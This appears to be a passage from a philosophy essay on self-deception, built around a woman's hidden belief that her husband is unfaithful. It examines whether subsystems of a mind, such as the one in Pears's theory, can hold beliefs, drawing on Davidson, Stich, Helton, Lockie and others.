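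If the argument from missing evidence worked, it would also show that the talking part's trust in Ralph is not a belief. That part can't use the lipstick or the friend's report as evidence, so it lacks even more of the relevant evidence than the driving part does. No part of Agnes would then believe anything about Ralph's fidelity, although she plans their anniversary and sincerely says that he is faithful. A philosopher who already thinks she is somewhere between believing and not believing might accept this result. Pears couldn't, because there would be no irrational belief for him to explain.

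The argument is an even bigger problem for Pears's own division. On one of his descriptions, the subsystem can have both the main system's evidence and the cautionary belief. It also has the information, which the main system lacks, that a wish is sustaining Agnes's trust. That information is relevant evidence, because people usually have reason to reconsider a belief when they learn that they hold it only because they want to. The subsystem would then have more of Agnes's total evidence than the main system, so the argument would count against the main system's having beliefs before it counted against the subsystem's.

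### Which stored information does Agnes have as evidence?

A defender of the argument could reply that Agnes's evidence includes only what she can call to mind. The talking part would then have her total evidence, and only the hidden part would lack it. Whether this reply works depends on what it takes to have evidence, which philosophers dispute.

Richard Feldman gave the narrowest answer, that the evidence people have at a given time is only what they are thinking of then. Perrine (2018), in *Evidentialism, Knowledge, and Evidence Possession*, objects that he knows he lives in China even while in dreamless sleep. If knowledge requires a belief that fits one's evidence, as Feldman's theory says, then on the narrow view most of what people know would stop being knowledge whenever they thought about something else. The view would also make it far too easy for Agnes to be rational. While she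 thought only of Ralph's reassurance, it would be all the evidence she had, so she could become rational just by turning her attention to it.

On the widest view, a person's total evidence includes everything stored in her mind. The lipstick is then part of Agnes's evidence wherever in her mind it is stored, and each part lacks some of the total. Kevin McCain, following Feldman, thinks this view is too permissive. He imagines Sara, a woman in her thirties with a deeply buried memory that it rained on a particular day in March when she was three. She could recover the memory only through years of training and therapy. It seems wrong to say that she already has good evidence about the weather that day.

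McCain's own view, which lies between these two, is that people have a piece of information as evidence on a question if they are aware of it or are disposed to bring it to mind when they consider that question. When Agnes considers whether Ralph is faithful, she thinks of his reassurance and has got into the habit of not thinking about the lipstick on the shirt. On McCain's view, the lipstick would therefore not be part of her evidence on that question.

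Perrine makes the same kind of objection with the example of Ray, a racist who is also a leading scholar of child development. Ray's own studies conclusively show that children of a certain race are slower to acquire certain skills. When he asks himself why he believes this, he thinks of his prejudices instead of the studies. Yet he could summarise the studies to a jury, and they still seem to be evidence he has. We could amend McCain's view to count as evidence whatever a person can bring to mind by reflecting on the question. Ray's studies would then count, as would the lipstick if Agnes could recall it.

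Perrine also has a counterexample to the amended view. Hal has disabilities that leave him with a very short attention span, and he can't follow a train of thought. He knows that his sister lives in Nashville and remembers visiting her there. If someone asks him where she lives, the memories come back and he answers correctly. At other times he can't reflect on the question, but the memories still seem to be his evidence. A subsystem may be no better at reflection than Hal, but that alone doesn't show that it has no evidence of its own. Perrine doubts that anyone will find a satisfactory account of what it is to have evidence.

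The defender could still count as Agnes's evidence only what she can consciously bring to mind. The talking part would then have her total evidence, and the hidden part wouldn't. But this comes close to assuming that Agnes is the talking part. If the hidden part is not Agnes, it is unclear why its states must be sensitive to her evidence to count as beliefs, since my neighbour has beliefs without access to my evidence.

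In *Unconscious Evidence*, Lyons argues that some unconscious states belong to a person's evidence. When you look at a red sky and immediately think it is a beautiful sunset, you are relying on your belief that it is evening, since a sunrise would look the same. That belief never crosses your mind, but if you had no good reason to think it was evening, you would have no good reason to think you were seeing a sunset. Lyons concludes that the unconscious belief is part of your evidence. In his view, a state is evidence for a belief only if it helps cause the belief and the belief's justification depends on whether the state is justified.

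States inside the visual system don't pass this test. Your visual system works on the assumption that light comes from above. Even if you had good reason to doubt this assumption, your belief that there is a chair in front of you would be no less justified, as long as you didn't know that your vision relied on it. Lyons calls such an assumption subpersonal, meaning that it belongs to something contained in the person and not to the person.

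We can apply Lyons's test to Agnes. Suppose on a Thursday afternoon she suddenly feels sure that she won't enjoy going into town, without thinking of the restaurant. If she had good reason to think her friend was a habitual liar, she would have less reason to be sure. So the hidden information seems to play the same role as the belief that it is evening. She also picked it up from a single remark, whereas Lyons says systems such as vision learn slowly, from many examples. By his test, the information seems to be Agnes's own evidence even though she isn't conscious of it, so her total evidence must include more than she can call to mind.

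Lyons denies that subpersonal assumptions can serve as the person's evidence, but he doesn't deny that they are beliefs of a kind. So even if the hidden state turned out to be subpersonal, his view wouldn't imply that it isn't a belief.

### Could the hidden state change?

The argument from missing evidence is strongest if "answer to" means "be able to change in response to". Grace Helton's *The Revisability View of Belief* defends a condition of this kind, on which a mental state is a belief only if it can be rationally revised in response to any available and sufficiently strong evidence against it. The state need not have come from good evidence, and it need not ever change, as long as it would change in some possible circumstances, given how the believer's psychology works. The change must also be in the right direction and come about in the right way. If you read that the government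 has captured an alien, fall off your chair in shock, hit your head, and lose your belief that there are no aliens because of the blow, you haven't revised it rationally.

Helton argues that believers must be able to revise their beliefs when strong available evidence conflicts with them. Believers ought to make such revisions, at least if no other evidence outweighs the conflict, and rationality can't require people to do what their psychology makes impossible. For example, we don't blame someone who can't read Mandarin for failing to notice that a translation contradicts the Mandarin original. Helton says the argument covers beliefs that are compartmentalised from the rest of a person's mind.

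We might doubt that "ought" implies "can" here. Dunn (2010), in *Bayesian Epistemology and Having Evidence*, considers a similar objection to theories that require people to have probabilistically coherent beliefs, which nobody fully manages. He concludes that such theories are for evaluating beliefs, not for guiding action. If the rule about revising beliefs is also only a standard for evaluating them, a belief could fall short of it even if it could not be revised to meet it. Helton replies to this kind of point that revising a state might be rationally better without being required, just as it would be better if you could leap across a mile-wide chasm to save a child, but you are not required to. The disagreement is over whether beliefs are subject to real requirements or only to a standard of what would be better.

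Helton gives an example of what the condition rules out. After a small brain injury, a woman can't revise her view that the farmers' market is on Fridays. She sees flyers saying that it has moved to Sunday, her friends tell her so, and she even comes across it on a Sunday. She still says that the market is on Fridays, plans around it, and turns up every Friday. Helton denies that she believes the market is on Fridays, because nothing could change her mind.

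Stubbornness alone is not enough to fail the test. Strong feeling can stop someone from revising a belief they are able to revise, just as thick padding can stop a fragile glass from breaking. Avoiding the evidence isn't enough either. In an experiment by Schwind and colleagues that Helton describes, people who could choose one of eight arguments about cognitive enhancement tended to choose one they already agreed with, and their views hardly moved. When the researchers encouraged people in a variant of the experiment to read an argument against their own view, their views became more moderate. Agnes's detours could likewise be keeping her from evidence that would change her mind.

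To apply the test to a walled-off part, we again have to say whose evidence is meant. Helton counts evidence as available only if the subject is aware of it. If the driving part is the subject, Ralph's reassurance is not available to it, so its failure to respond doesn't count against it. If no contrary evidence could ever reach the part, its state would pass trivially, because Helton passes any state that available evidence never contradicts. But passing in this way would be no reason to call the state a belief. Revisability is only one necessary condition, and even a state that couldn't change would pass if it were sealed off from contrary evidence.

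If Agnes is the subject, the reassurance is available to her because she has heard it. This seems closer to Helton's view of such cases. In one example, a man believes that his husband is cheating on him but can't admit it to himself. He sincerely says his husband is faithful, but feels sad when his husband calls yet again to say he is working late. Helton attributes the belief to the man himself, not to a part of him. On this reading, the hidden state is a belief only if evidence Agnes has could, in some circumstances, change it.

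That depends on what maintains the wall. In Pears's theory a wish does, and the subsystem exists only while there is something to hide. If Agnes stopped caring whether Ralph was faithful, the wall would presumably disappear and the evidence would reach the hidden state. When Helton asks whether someone could revise a belief in a friend's innocence, she includes circumstances in which the affection is gone, so a wish should count as padding too. A wall built permanently into Agnes's brain would be more like the brain injury. No change in her feelings would let the evidence through, so the hidden state would not be one of her beliefs.

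We could look for signs of which it is. Suppose the friend calls to say that the woman at the restaurant was Ralph's cousin, and Agnes cheerfully accepts this. If she then starts driving home the short way, the state behind the detours has probably changed in response to evidence. If she keeps taking the long way, the news may not have reached that state, or may have reached it without changing it. Only a state that stays the same after the news has reached it is like the woman's view about the market. If Agnes also began, without knowing why, to drive around the street where the cousin was staying, we would have some reason to think the news had reached the state.

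## How many other beliefs and inferences does a single belief need?

Suppose the news about the cousin does get through, and Agnes starts driving home the short way. The state behind her detours has responded to evidence. But a smoke alarm stops sounding when the smoke clears, and few people would say it had changed its mind. One thing the alarm lacks is other beliefs, such as beliefs about what smoke is or what a fire could do to a house. Some philosophers think that nothing can have just one belief, or a handful, which gives them a different objection to ascribing beliefs to a walled-off part of Agnes.

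Suppose Agnes's five-year-old nephew overhears that Ralph is having an affair, and thinks an affair is a kind of party. He repeats it to his friends, and says it's true if anyone asks, but he doesn't believe that Ralph is unfaithful. To believe that, he would need to know roughly what a marriage is, that husbands and wives usually promise not to have other lovers, and that Ralph is married to his aunt. Each of these beliefs depends on others in turn, since nobody could know what a marriage is without knowing something about people and promises.

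Holism about belief is the view that a state is a belief with a given content only because of its relations to many other beliefs. Holists needn't list which other beliefs are required. Agnes's friend could believe that Ralph is unfaithful while thinking marriage is a silly institution, or being wrong about how long the couple have been married. But if we took away her other beliefs one by one, eventually nothing would be left to make the remaining state about Ralph's fidelity.

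### Information that nobody has

In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) describes a computer that stores an airline's timetable and can tell us when the Tuesday flight from Turin to London departs. He denies that the computer knows the departure time, because it doesn't know what flights are, where Turin is, or that Tuesday comes once a week. Davidson, writing in 1990, had no objection in principle to a thinking machine. Someone could easily add these facts and more. But he held that until a system contains much of the basic information that people have, we can say only that information is present in it as a representation, and we can't interpret the system as having that information.

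Davidson said the same about goals and strategies, which matters for Pears because he ascribes a plan to the subsystem. To want to win at chess, for example, a player needs a general idea of winning, of rules, and of activities that people do for their own sake. Ordinary desires also compete with other desires and grow stale after repeated frustration, but Pears's subsystem has only one wish, so that wish has nothing to compete with. By Davidson's standard, the subsystem could represent a plan to deceive Agnes, as the computer represents the timetable, without having that plan.

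Davidson's reason is that we identify beliefs largely by their logical relations to one another. If we are certain that a woman believes Honolulu is west of Tahiti, we shouldn't take a remark of hers to show that she also believes Tahiti is west of Honolulu, because we have more likely misunderstood the remark. Davidson thought that a state with very different relations to her other beliefs would be a different belief, and that a state whose relations to them made no sense at all wouldn't be a belief. This is a stronger claim than that people seldom contradict themselves.

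Suppose that one of Agnes's states does nothing except make her turn the car away from a certain street. We could label it "Ralph is having an affair", but "that street is unpleasant" and "turn left here" would fit just as well. The first label would be justified only if the state were suitably connected with other states. For instance, it would have to count against the idea that Ralph has been faithful all year and in favour of the idea that some other woman knows him well.

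How rational the network must be depends on how we read Davidson's principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter must find people largely rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism* distinguishes two readings. On the stronger one, the interpreter tries to maximise agreement, and so finds the other person consistent, right about most things and fond of what is good. On the weaker one, the interpreter only has to minimise inexplicable errors, and makes allowances for what the other person could have known. The weaker reading makes it easier to ascribe beliefs to a walled-off part. If a part of Agnes is too sure of the affair because Ralph's reassurance never reached it, its error is easy to explain. But even on the weaker reading, the part needs enough connected states for an interpreter to tell what it is wrong about.

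Davidson also required beliefs to have a causal history. A creature can't have thoughts about squid, for example, unless those thoughts somehow trace back to squid. Pears's subsystem is connected to Ralph only through the main system, but this shouldn't prevent it from having beliefs about him, because Davidson doesn't say that the causal route must be direct.

Cornwell (2002), in *Epistemological Holism and Semantic Holism*, argues against holism that many concepts are skills of identifying things, which people can develop independently of their other beliefs. We teach a baby that this is a rattle and that is Mommy without first giving her a theory of either. If Cornwell is right, a part of Agnes might be able to think about Ralph just by being able to recognise him. The argument applies less well to the concept of infidelity, because nobody can recognise infidelity on sight without knowing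 a good deal about couples.

Holists also have to avoid requiring too many connections between beliefs. Davidson said that mental states depend on one another "without limit". If every difference in someone's other beliefs changed the content of a given belief, Agnes and her friend could never disagree about Ralph, because they would never be considering the same claim. A sensible holist will therefore require only enough of the right connections, and accept that "enough" is vague.

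### Stich's subdoxastic states

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, described states that carry information and help to produce beliefs without being beliefs themselves. He called them subdoxastic and gave three examples.

After hearing a few examples, most people can sort new sentences in their language into grammatical and ungrammatical ones, but can't say how they do it. Presumably they have states that store information about the grammar.

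Bela Julesz showed people random patterns of black and white dots, one pattern to each eye. People saw no depth when the two patterns were identical, but when he shifted a section of one pattern sideways, that section seemed to stand in front of the rest or behind it. Something in the visual system must register the difference between the two images, though the viewers know nothing about it.

E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a girl, one of which he had retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly found her more attractive in the retouched photograph, and generally couldn't say how the two differed.

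Stich thought we refuse to call these states beliefs because they lack two features, one of which is access to consciousness. Adults can normally report what they believe when asked, and become aware of it when they attend to it. Nobody can do this with the rules of their grammar, which is why linguists have to work so hard to discover them.

The other feature is inferential integration. Beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", in Stich's phrase, because almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable additional beliefs. Suppose you believe that if a certain grammatical rule holds, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If you also believe that the rule holds, you will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But if your language system merely uses the rule, you won't draw that conclusion. Subdoxastic states are also hard to reach by inference. A reliable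 informant or an instrument reading could convince you that a dot falls on a certain point of your left retina, but couldn't put your visual system into the state that registers the dot there.

Stich needed integration to explain why Hess's men had no belief about the pupils in the photographs, because some of them might have noticed the pupils if asked. A woman can also give her mother's maiden name when asked, even if she wasn't thinking of it. But Stich thought that she believed it all along, whereas the question about the pupils would cause a man to form a new belief. Before the question, a man who thought that the earlobes in one photograph were enlarged would be unlikely to conclude that several features were. His head contained information about the pupils, but it wasn't available to combine with his belief about the earlobes.

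Gilbert Harman argued for a much broader notion of belief. He held that perception involves inference starting from the stimulation of the retina, and that people use these stimulations in inference as they use beliefs, so there is some reason to call them beliefs. Stich agreed that the visual system may well make inferences, but denied that only beliefs can take part in them. If he is right, showing that a part of Agnes reasons does not show that it believes anything. A part that combined the friend's report with the fact that it was Thursday, and turned the car, would be making an inference, but that inference might be as specialised as the visual system's inferences about dots. To decide whether the state was a belief, we would need to know how many other inferences it could take part in.

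### Is Pears's cautionary belief a belief?

The cautionary belief, that it would be irrational to believe that Ralph is faithful, meets Stich's access condition even though it is outside Agnes's consciousness. Stich had qualms about psychoanalysis but didn't want to rule out its unconscious beliefs by definition, so he claimed only that people have access to their beliefs when no psychological mechanism is blocking it. He thought we might accept a state as a belief if we had evidence that something was actively keeping it from consciousness, but would be much more reluctant if the state was closed to consciousness by nature. In Pears's theory, the wish blocks access to the cautionary belief, and Agnes may even be aware of the belief now and then.

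The cautionary belief is only partly integrated with Agnes's other beliefs. It is easy to infer, since the Thursdays, the phone bill and the friend's report all support it, as would an anonymous letter. But while it stays hidden, Agnes infers very little from it. She doesn't conclude that she ought to see a solicitor, that her friend was trying to help, or that she is a worse judge of character than she had thought. Only the subsystem uses the belief, and it does so only to keep the deception going.

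Stich made no explicit exception for blocked inferences. But he described integration in terms of potential inferences, so it seems fair to ask what Agnes would infer without the wish. She might well draw all three conclusions within the hour. A rule of grammar, by contrast, would stay cut off from her other beliefs whatever she wished. The cautionary belief passes the integration test too if we count the inferences it would enter without the wish, but not if we count only those it can enter while it is hidden.

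Agnes's flashes of doubt don't settle which way to count, because a hidden belief may have surfaced or she may have formed the belief only then, as Hess's men might have formed one if he had asked them about the pupils.

Even if the cautionary belief passes, this doesn't help Pears as much as he needs. It passes because it could combine in inferences with Agnes's beliefs about solicitors, friends and her own judgement. That is a reason to think it is one of Agnes's beliefs, which a wish has cut off from the others, but not that a subsystem with one wish and a few other states could have had it by itself.

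### Recombining thoughts

Someone who can think that Ralph is unfaithful and that the friend is lying can also think that Ralph is lying. In 1982 the philosopher Gareth Evans stated this as a general condition, the generality constraint, which says that whoever can think that a is F and that b is G can think that a is G. Clapp and Duhau (2011), in *Varieties of the Generality Constraint*, quote his picture of a thought as the point where two series cross, one of thoughts that different things have the same property and the other of thoughts that the same thing has different properties. For Evans, having a thought means exercising several abilities together, such as the ability to think of Ralph and the ability to think of someone as unfaithful. Someone who has these abilities should be able to combine them with others.

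A simple alarm inside Agnes would not meet this condition. If it could register only that Ralph was unfaithful, and never that he was tired or that the friend was unfaithful, we would have no reason to think it had separate ideas of Ralph and of infidelity.

It is less clear how much recombining is necessary. Evans exempted combinations that make no sense, which would include "Caesar is prime", and he conceded that human thought may only approximate to the constraint. Clapp and Duhau show that the constraint's force depends on what we mean by being able to have a thought, by entertaining one, and by the range of recombinations. It is implausible if we interpret all three strictly and trivial if we interpret them all loosely. *The Generality of Particular Thought* likewise argues against a strong version and for a weaker one. The version most relevant to Agnes is Elisabeth Camp's, which requires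 that a thinker be able to have a thought independently of any particular stimulus. A part of Agnes that registered the affair only when the restaurant came into view would not meet this requirement.

Even on its strictest reading, the constraint requires less than Davidson does, because it covers only the ideas a thinker already has. A part that could think of three people and four properties would need to be capable of just twelve simple thoughts, and it could have them all while knowing very little. So the constraint doesn't rule out ascribing beliefs to small parts, as long as they can recombine their few ideas.

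The cautionary belief is complex, however, because it concerns a belief, some evidence and what it would be irrational to think. A subsystem that can think it irrational for the main system to trust Ralph should also be able to think the same about trusting the friend. If it can think about itself, it should be able to wonder whether its own plan is irrational. These are quite general powers of criticism for a subsystem that exists only to protect one belief.

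### An illusion that survives knowledge

The philosopher Jerry Fodor described parts of the mind that are cut off in a different way. He called a mental system, or module, informationally encapsulated if it can't use information from elsewhere in the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines are the same length, but one ends in arrowheads and the other in reversed arrowheads, which makes the second look longer. Someone who measures the lines will stop believing that they differ in length, but the second will still look longer. Cornwell explains that this person has blocked the step from how the lines seem to how they are, while the module goes on producing the same appearance.

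Encapsulation restricts the information a module can use, but it doesn't stop the person from using the module's results. Her belief that the lines look unequal is an ordinary belief, which she can mention to a friend or use in a lecture on vision. Pears's subsystem is nearly the opposite, because it can draw on much of what Agnes knows, but she can't use its conclusion in her own reasoning. A visual module is therefore a poor model for it, and modules' lack of access to what the person knows doesn't show that the subsystem can't have beliefs.

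Encapsulation can also be partial. In one of Cornwell's examples, you see someone too far away to recognise, a companion says "That's Mary", and suddenly the figure seems to be Mary. Cornwell suggests that hearing the name made a module for recognising Mary more sensitive.

### Giving the part a network

If isolation comes in degrees, we need to know how isolated a state can be and still count as a belief. Neither Davidson nor Stich gives a threshold. Stich allowed that a state can represent something to a greater or lesser degree, depending on how closely it resembles the corresponding belief in its causes, its inferences and its other effects. A state that makes Agnes take the long way home, shop elsewhere and change the subject has more uses than a rule of grammar, though far fewer than her belief that Ralph works late on Thursdays. We could call it somewhat like a belief, but that isn't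 enough for someone who thinks that the part is planning a deception, because the plan requires beliefs about which topics are risky, what the friend might say next and what Agnes finds reassuring.

Perhaps the driving part has a large network of its own. Holism requires a believer to have many connected beliefs, but doesn't require them to be Agnes's. If the driving part had its own beliefs about marriages, restaurants and the layout of the town, its state could be the belief that Ralph is unfaithful, even if little or none of this reached the part that talks.

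This meets the holist's objection, but the part would now know much of what Agnes knows, and would have to keep up with her. If the council made a street one-way, both would need to learn it. We would have explained one puzzling mind by adding a second that was nearly as complicated. We would also have to explain why the second mind only chose a route home, since we might expect something that understood marriage and believed that Ralph was having an affair to do more.

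If the two parts shared most of their beliefs and differed over a few, which is roughly how Davidson divided minds, the agent would not have to learn anything twice. The shared beliefs about marriages and restaurants would also help to give the hidden belief its content.

But a hidden belief that can combine with shared ones will produce more beliefs to hide. Suppose the hidden part and the main system both believe that if Ralph is having an affair, his assurances are lies, he isn't at the office on Thursdays, and some of the couple's savings have been spent on dinners. The hidden part also believes that he is having an affair, so it can draw all three conclusions, which it then has to keep from the main system too. Each conclusion can combine with further shared beliefs to produce still more. If the hidden part doesn't draw these conclusions, it has less to hide, but its state is also less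 like a belief.

A single belief need not require an unlimited number of other beliefs and inferences, because people never draw all the conclusions open to them. Lewis failed to draw an obvious one about the streets of Princeton, yet nobody doubts that he had the beliefs it followed from. A hidden belief could likewise have few effects at any one time, as long as it was capable of having others.

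Sharing therefore works as a reply to holism for someone who wants to separate a few of Agnes's beliefs from the rest, but it is much less useful for finding a small, simple part that believes things by itself. To know about the main system, Pears's seemingly small subsystem must know what Agnes has seen, what that evidence suggests and what would change her mind, so it must either have many beliefs of its own or rely on hers.

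Someone who insists on positing small parts could still say that they contain subdoxastic states rather than beliefs. A state that registered trouble near the restaurant and turned the car would explain Agnes's detours well enough. It wouldn't explain a plan to deceive her about Ralph, because a part that simple couldn't represent who Ralph was.

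## Is it the part that believes, or only the person?

Suppose we grant Pears that the part of Agnes that hides the cautionary belief has all the background knowledge a holist could ask for, including who Ralph is, what a marriage is and which topics would upset her. That part might well have beliefs, but it would also be very like a person. Saying that a homunculus inside Agnes is deceiving her doesn't do much to explain how she can deceive herself.

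### What must a censor know?

Sartre's objection to Freud's censor, in *Being and Nothingness* (1943), is a version of this worry. It depends on his view that nobody can know something without being conscious of knowing it. If the censor has to know what it represses, it must be conscious of what it is keeping from consciousness. The censor would then be deceiving itself, which is no easier to understand than Agnes deceiving herself.

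Lockie (2003), in *Depth psychology and self-deception*, replies that Sartre assumes what he needs to prove. A censor has to register a thought to block it, but Sartre treats registering the thought as being conscious of it. Modern psychologists generally accept that people process a lot of information without being aware of it. At a noisy party, for instance, people often notice their own name in a conversation they weren't following, so something in them must have been checking that conversation for it.

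An unconscious censor would still have to know a lot. Lockie points out that in early theories of attention, the mind could screen unattended information only for simple things, such as a loud bang, a scream or one's own name. "I went to that new restaurant on Thursday" is harmless from Agnes's dentist but alarming from the friend who saw Ralph there, and a filter that only picked out the word "restaurant" couldn't distinguish the two. Marraffa (2012), in *Remnants of Psychoanalysis*, endorses Jon Elster's view that Pears's subsystem would almost inevitably need some kind of consciousness, because it has to weigh different ways of satisfying the main system's wishes. This is less certain than Elster thought, because research cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy seems to show people pursuing goals flexibly without being aware of it. The research is controversial, however, and some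 philosophers doubt that it applies to self-deception.

Pears replied to Sartre that a censor only has to keep the belief out of the main system. Bordes (2001), in *Motivated Irrationality: The Case of Self-Deception*, objects that an inner planner with all the relevant information couldn't hide the plan from itself any more than a whole person could. But on Pears's view it doesn't need to. The puzzle returns only if a single part is both deceiver and deceived, which could happen if the subsystem itself wished to believe that Ralph is faithful, but not if it only wished the main system to believe it.

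### Why would a part of Agnes want to deceive her?

In *Self-Deception and the Nature of Mind*, Johnston (1988) classed Pears's theory as homuncularist. He asked how a deceiving part could have the abilities that deception requires, and why it would care what the rest of the person believed.

Deceiving someone for months takes skill. Griffioen compares the subsystem to a swindler who has to win back his victim's trust after a friend warns her that he is untrustworthy and she starts to notice his shifty glances. Unlike a swindler, who has practised on other people, Pears's subsystem formed recently, around one wish, and has had only Agnes to practise on. It might borrow her skill at reading people and changing the subject, but if the skill and the evidence are both hers, it is hard to see why the deceiving isn't hers too. Griffioen adds that a swindler relies on some complicity from his victim,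 so if Agnes's main system helps by not asking questions, she is doing some of the deceiving herself.

The subsystem's motive is no clearer. Gendler asks what it would gain. One answer is peace, since the two parts share a body and neither will sleep if Agnes spends the night crying. But they also share a bank account, and Ralph may be emptying it, which would harm them both. Griffioen considers whether the subsystem seeks pleasure for the conscious part whatever the consequences, and replies that this would make it much less rational than Pears took it to be.

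In Johnston's own explanation, which involves no deceiver, people who are anxious that something they want to be true may not be can come to believe it because the belief reduces their anxiety. He called this kind of process a mental tropism, borrowing the biologists' word for movements such as a plant's growth towards the light. That growth serves a purpose, but no part of the plant intends it. Likewise, Agnes might trust Ralph because trusting him calms her, though neither she nor any part of her planned it.

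According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Johnston accepted that self-deceivers hold both the true, unwelcome belief and the false one, and thought their efforts to avoid recognising the unwelcome one were characteristic of self-deception. So Agnes could still believe that Ralph is having an affair without a second believer inside her to manage that belief.

José Luis Bermúdez objects that accounts of self-deception without an intention can't explain why people deceive themselves about some things and not others. Agnes may wish she could sing well while knowing that she can't. If wishing were enough, she would deceive herself about her singing too. Bermúdez thinks an intention to deceive oneself explains the difference. But he must then explain why Agnes formed that intention about Ralph and not about her singing. Pears would likewise have to explain why a subsystem formed around one wish and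 not the other. Johnston can at least point out that her singing never made her anxious.

### Lockie's defence of motivated parts

Lockie argues that we can't explain some cases without assuming that a person has parts with their own motives. He defends a pared-down version of Freud's theory, without the id or the Oedipus complex. On this theory, the parts that make up a person have their own interests and can actively hide things from one another.

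Lockie's main argument applies to any theory on which self-deceivers fail to do something, such as attend to the evidence or spell out what it implies. If nothing motivates the failure, it is merely a mistake, like that of a stroke patient who can't notice things on her left. If something motivates it, he argues, some part of the mind must already have done what the person fails to do, because otherwise it couldn't know that the result would be unwelcome. For example, if Agnes ignores the phone bill because of what it suggests about Ralph, something in her has already worked out what it suggests.

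Lockie accepts that some cases don't fit this pattern, including one of Mele's about a girl called Beth, whose father has recently died. She enjoys remembering the times he played with her alone, and it hurts to remember him playing only with her brothers. Her attention drifts to the happy memories, so those come to mind when she later asks herself whom he loved best, and she concludes that it was her. No part of her had to foresee this conclusion, because the memories were pleasant or painful in themselves.

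Lockie thinks that Mele's case of Sam is different. Sam's wife, Sally, often works late, and people have seen her at a theatre and a bar with another man. A wife working late or going to the theatre, perhaps with her brother, isn't painful in itself. It hurts Sam only if he has taken it as a sign of adultery, so Lockie concludes that Sam drew that inference before he avoided it. Agnes is more like Sam than like Beth, since a phone number isn't painful in itself either.

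Lockie also imagines a man, Michael, who as a child watched his mother die slowly of bowel cancer. He now hates hospitals, turns off medical programmes and ignores an odd-looking mole until it is too late. A general dread of anything medical would explain his behaviour, even if he never recognised the mole as dangerous. But if his mother had died of skin cancer, he would have known what such a mole could mean, and Lockie thinks it far more likely that he realised it might be dangerous and avoided the thought.

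Mele replies that evidence of an affair can feel threatening even to someone who doesn't think it outweighs the evidence against one. He suggests that Sam may only want to put off thinking about something painful. This seems right, but Sam must still have some idea of what the evidence is evidence for. So Lockie has shown that avoiding the evidence often requires some grasp of what it means, but not that this grasp is a belief that there is an affair, or that it belongs to a part with its own interests. Agnes herself, for example, might glimpse what the phone bill suggests, feel sick, and put it back in the drawer.

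Lockie says the word "controller" implies only that some part of the mind exercises executive control on a given occasion, and needn't refer to a single permanent censor. Such a part could exist in Agnes for only the second it took her to look away from the bill. It would be easier to believe in than Pears's subsystem, but it could hardly sustain a deception for months.

### Could the subsystem deceive itself?

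A part that can weigh evidence and act on its wishes could presumably deceive itself too. Suppose Agnes's subsystem wants to believe it is protecting her, although it can tell that she is sleeping badly and has begun to avoid her friend. If it persuaded itself that she was better off, Pears's method would explain this self-deception by positing a smaller subsystem inside it. That subsystem could deceive itself as well, and so on.

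An infinite regress arises only if every deceiver needs another one inside it, and a part that could deceive itself might never do so. Griffioen thinks Pears risks this regress when he claims that the subsystem knows why it acts but lacks the awareness needed to avow its intention. She argues that if the subsystem's reasons are not available to it, we may need a further agent to hold them.

Dennett and William Lycan gave homuncular functionalism as a general reply to worries about inner agents. On this view, we can explain what a person does by positing inner agents, as long as each is simpler than the whole person. To explain how Agnes recognises a friend in a crowd, we might suppose that one part of her finds edges, another groups the edges into faces, and another compares the faces with ones she has seen before. None of these parts can recognise a friend. We can keep dividing them into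 simpler parts until a machine could do the work of each. Lockie thinks Dennett and Fodor disposed of the homunculus objection long ago.

This reply doesn't obviously cover Pears's "anthropoid" subsystem, which has narrower interests than Agnes but isn't simpler in the way that matters. We wanted to explain how someone could see what the evidence means and steer her own thinking away from it, and the subsystem does this as well as a whole person could.

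We could divide the subsystem further. Perhaps Agnes has an inner alarm that goes off at topics that have upset her before, and a habit of turning her attention elsewhere when it does. The relief she feels each time strengthens the habit. None of these parts could plan anything. Bordes thinks that this kind of analysis refutes theories like Pears's, because it shows that the intention to deceive is only apparent. That goes too far, since Agnes presumably consists of simple mechanisms too, and her intention to buy milk is real. But if an alarm, a habit and some relief are enough to explain the detours, we no longer have any reason to think that a part of her is planning them.

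### Can anything smaller than a person believe?

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker would object to ascribing beliefs to any subsystem, however simple. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they criticised scientists who write that the brain believes, decides or interprets things. They argued that only whole creatures do these things, and that ascribing them to a part is a confusion, which they called the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. On this view, saying that a brain believes something is like saying that one of a clock's cogs keeps time.

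Bennett and Hacker followed Wittgenstein, who held that we can say only of human beings, and of things that behave like them, that they see or are conscious. We find out what people believe from what they say and do and how they react. Agnes can blush, change the subject or slam a door, but her subsystem can't. If Pears pointed to the detours as the subsystem's behaviour, Bennett and Hacker could answer that it was Agnes who took them. In their view, saying that the subsystem believes something is nonsense rather than false, unless it is just a colourful way of saying that Agnes is in two minds.

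Dennett agreed that we shouldn't confuse people with their parts. In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), he had distinguished personal from subpersonal explanations. A personal explanation gives someone's reasons. For example, Agnes took the long way home because she didn't want to see Ralph's car outside the restaurant. A subpersonal explanation describes how the parts of a person work, such as how Agnes's brain turned the sound of her friend's voice into words. It would be silly to ask for her reasons here, because turning the sound into words isn't something she did.

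Dennett thought it could be useful to describe a part as having something like beliefs, in a weaker sense than people do. In his reply to Bennett and Hacker, he denied that the ordinary use of words settles which things we may describe this way. He applied his usual test, which is whether the description helps us predict and explain what the part does. On this view, "her subsystem believes the restaurant is risky" makes sense even if it turns out not to be useful.

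Pears's subsystem doesn't fit well into either kind of explanation. It isn't Agnes, so an account of its workings ought to be subpersonal, yet Pears explains what it does by giving its reasons. Marraffa quotes the philosopher Sebastian Gardner's restatement of Sartre's objection to Freud, which is that this kind of theory turns from the person to her parts but then has to treat the parts as people for the explanation to work. Marraffa thinks the objection also applies to theories like Pears's. Dennett could accept talk of a part's reasons as a first step, provided that someone later explained how the part works without appealing to reasons. Pears couldn't give that explanation, because he had no account of how the subsystem influences Agnes's thinking.

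Carrie Figdor goes further than Dennett, arguing in *Pieces of Mind* (2018) that some psychological words apply literally to parts of creatures, in the same sense as to people. Her argument relies on mathematical models. In one widely used model of human decisions, evidence for each option builds up until it reaches a threshold, and the person then chooses. This model also fits fruit flies choosing between smells, and researchers use other models of learning and choice to describe neurons. Figdor thinks that when the same model fits a person and a fly or a neuron, we have discovered that the psychological word applies more widely than we thought.

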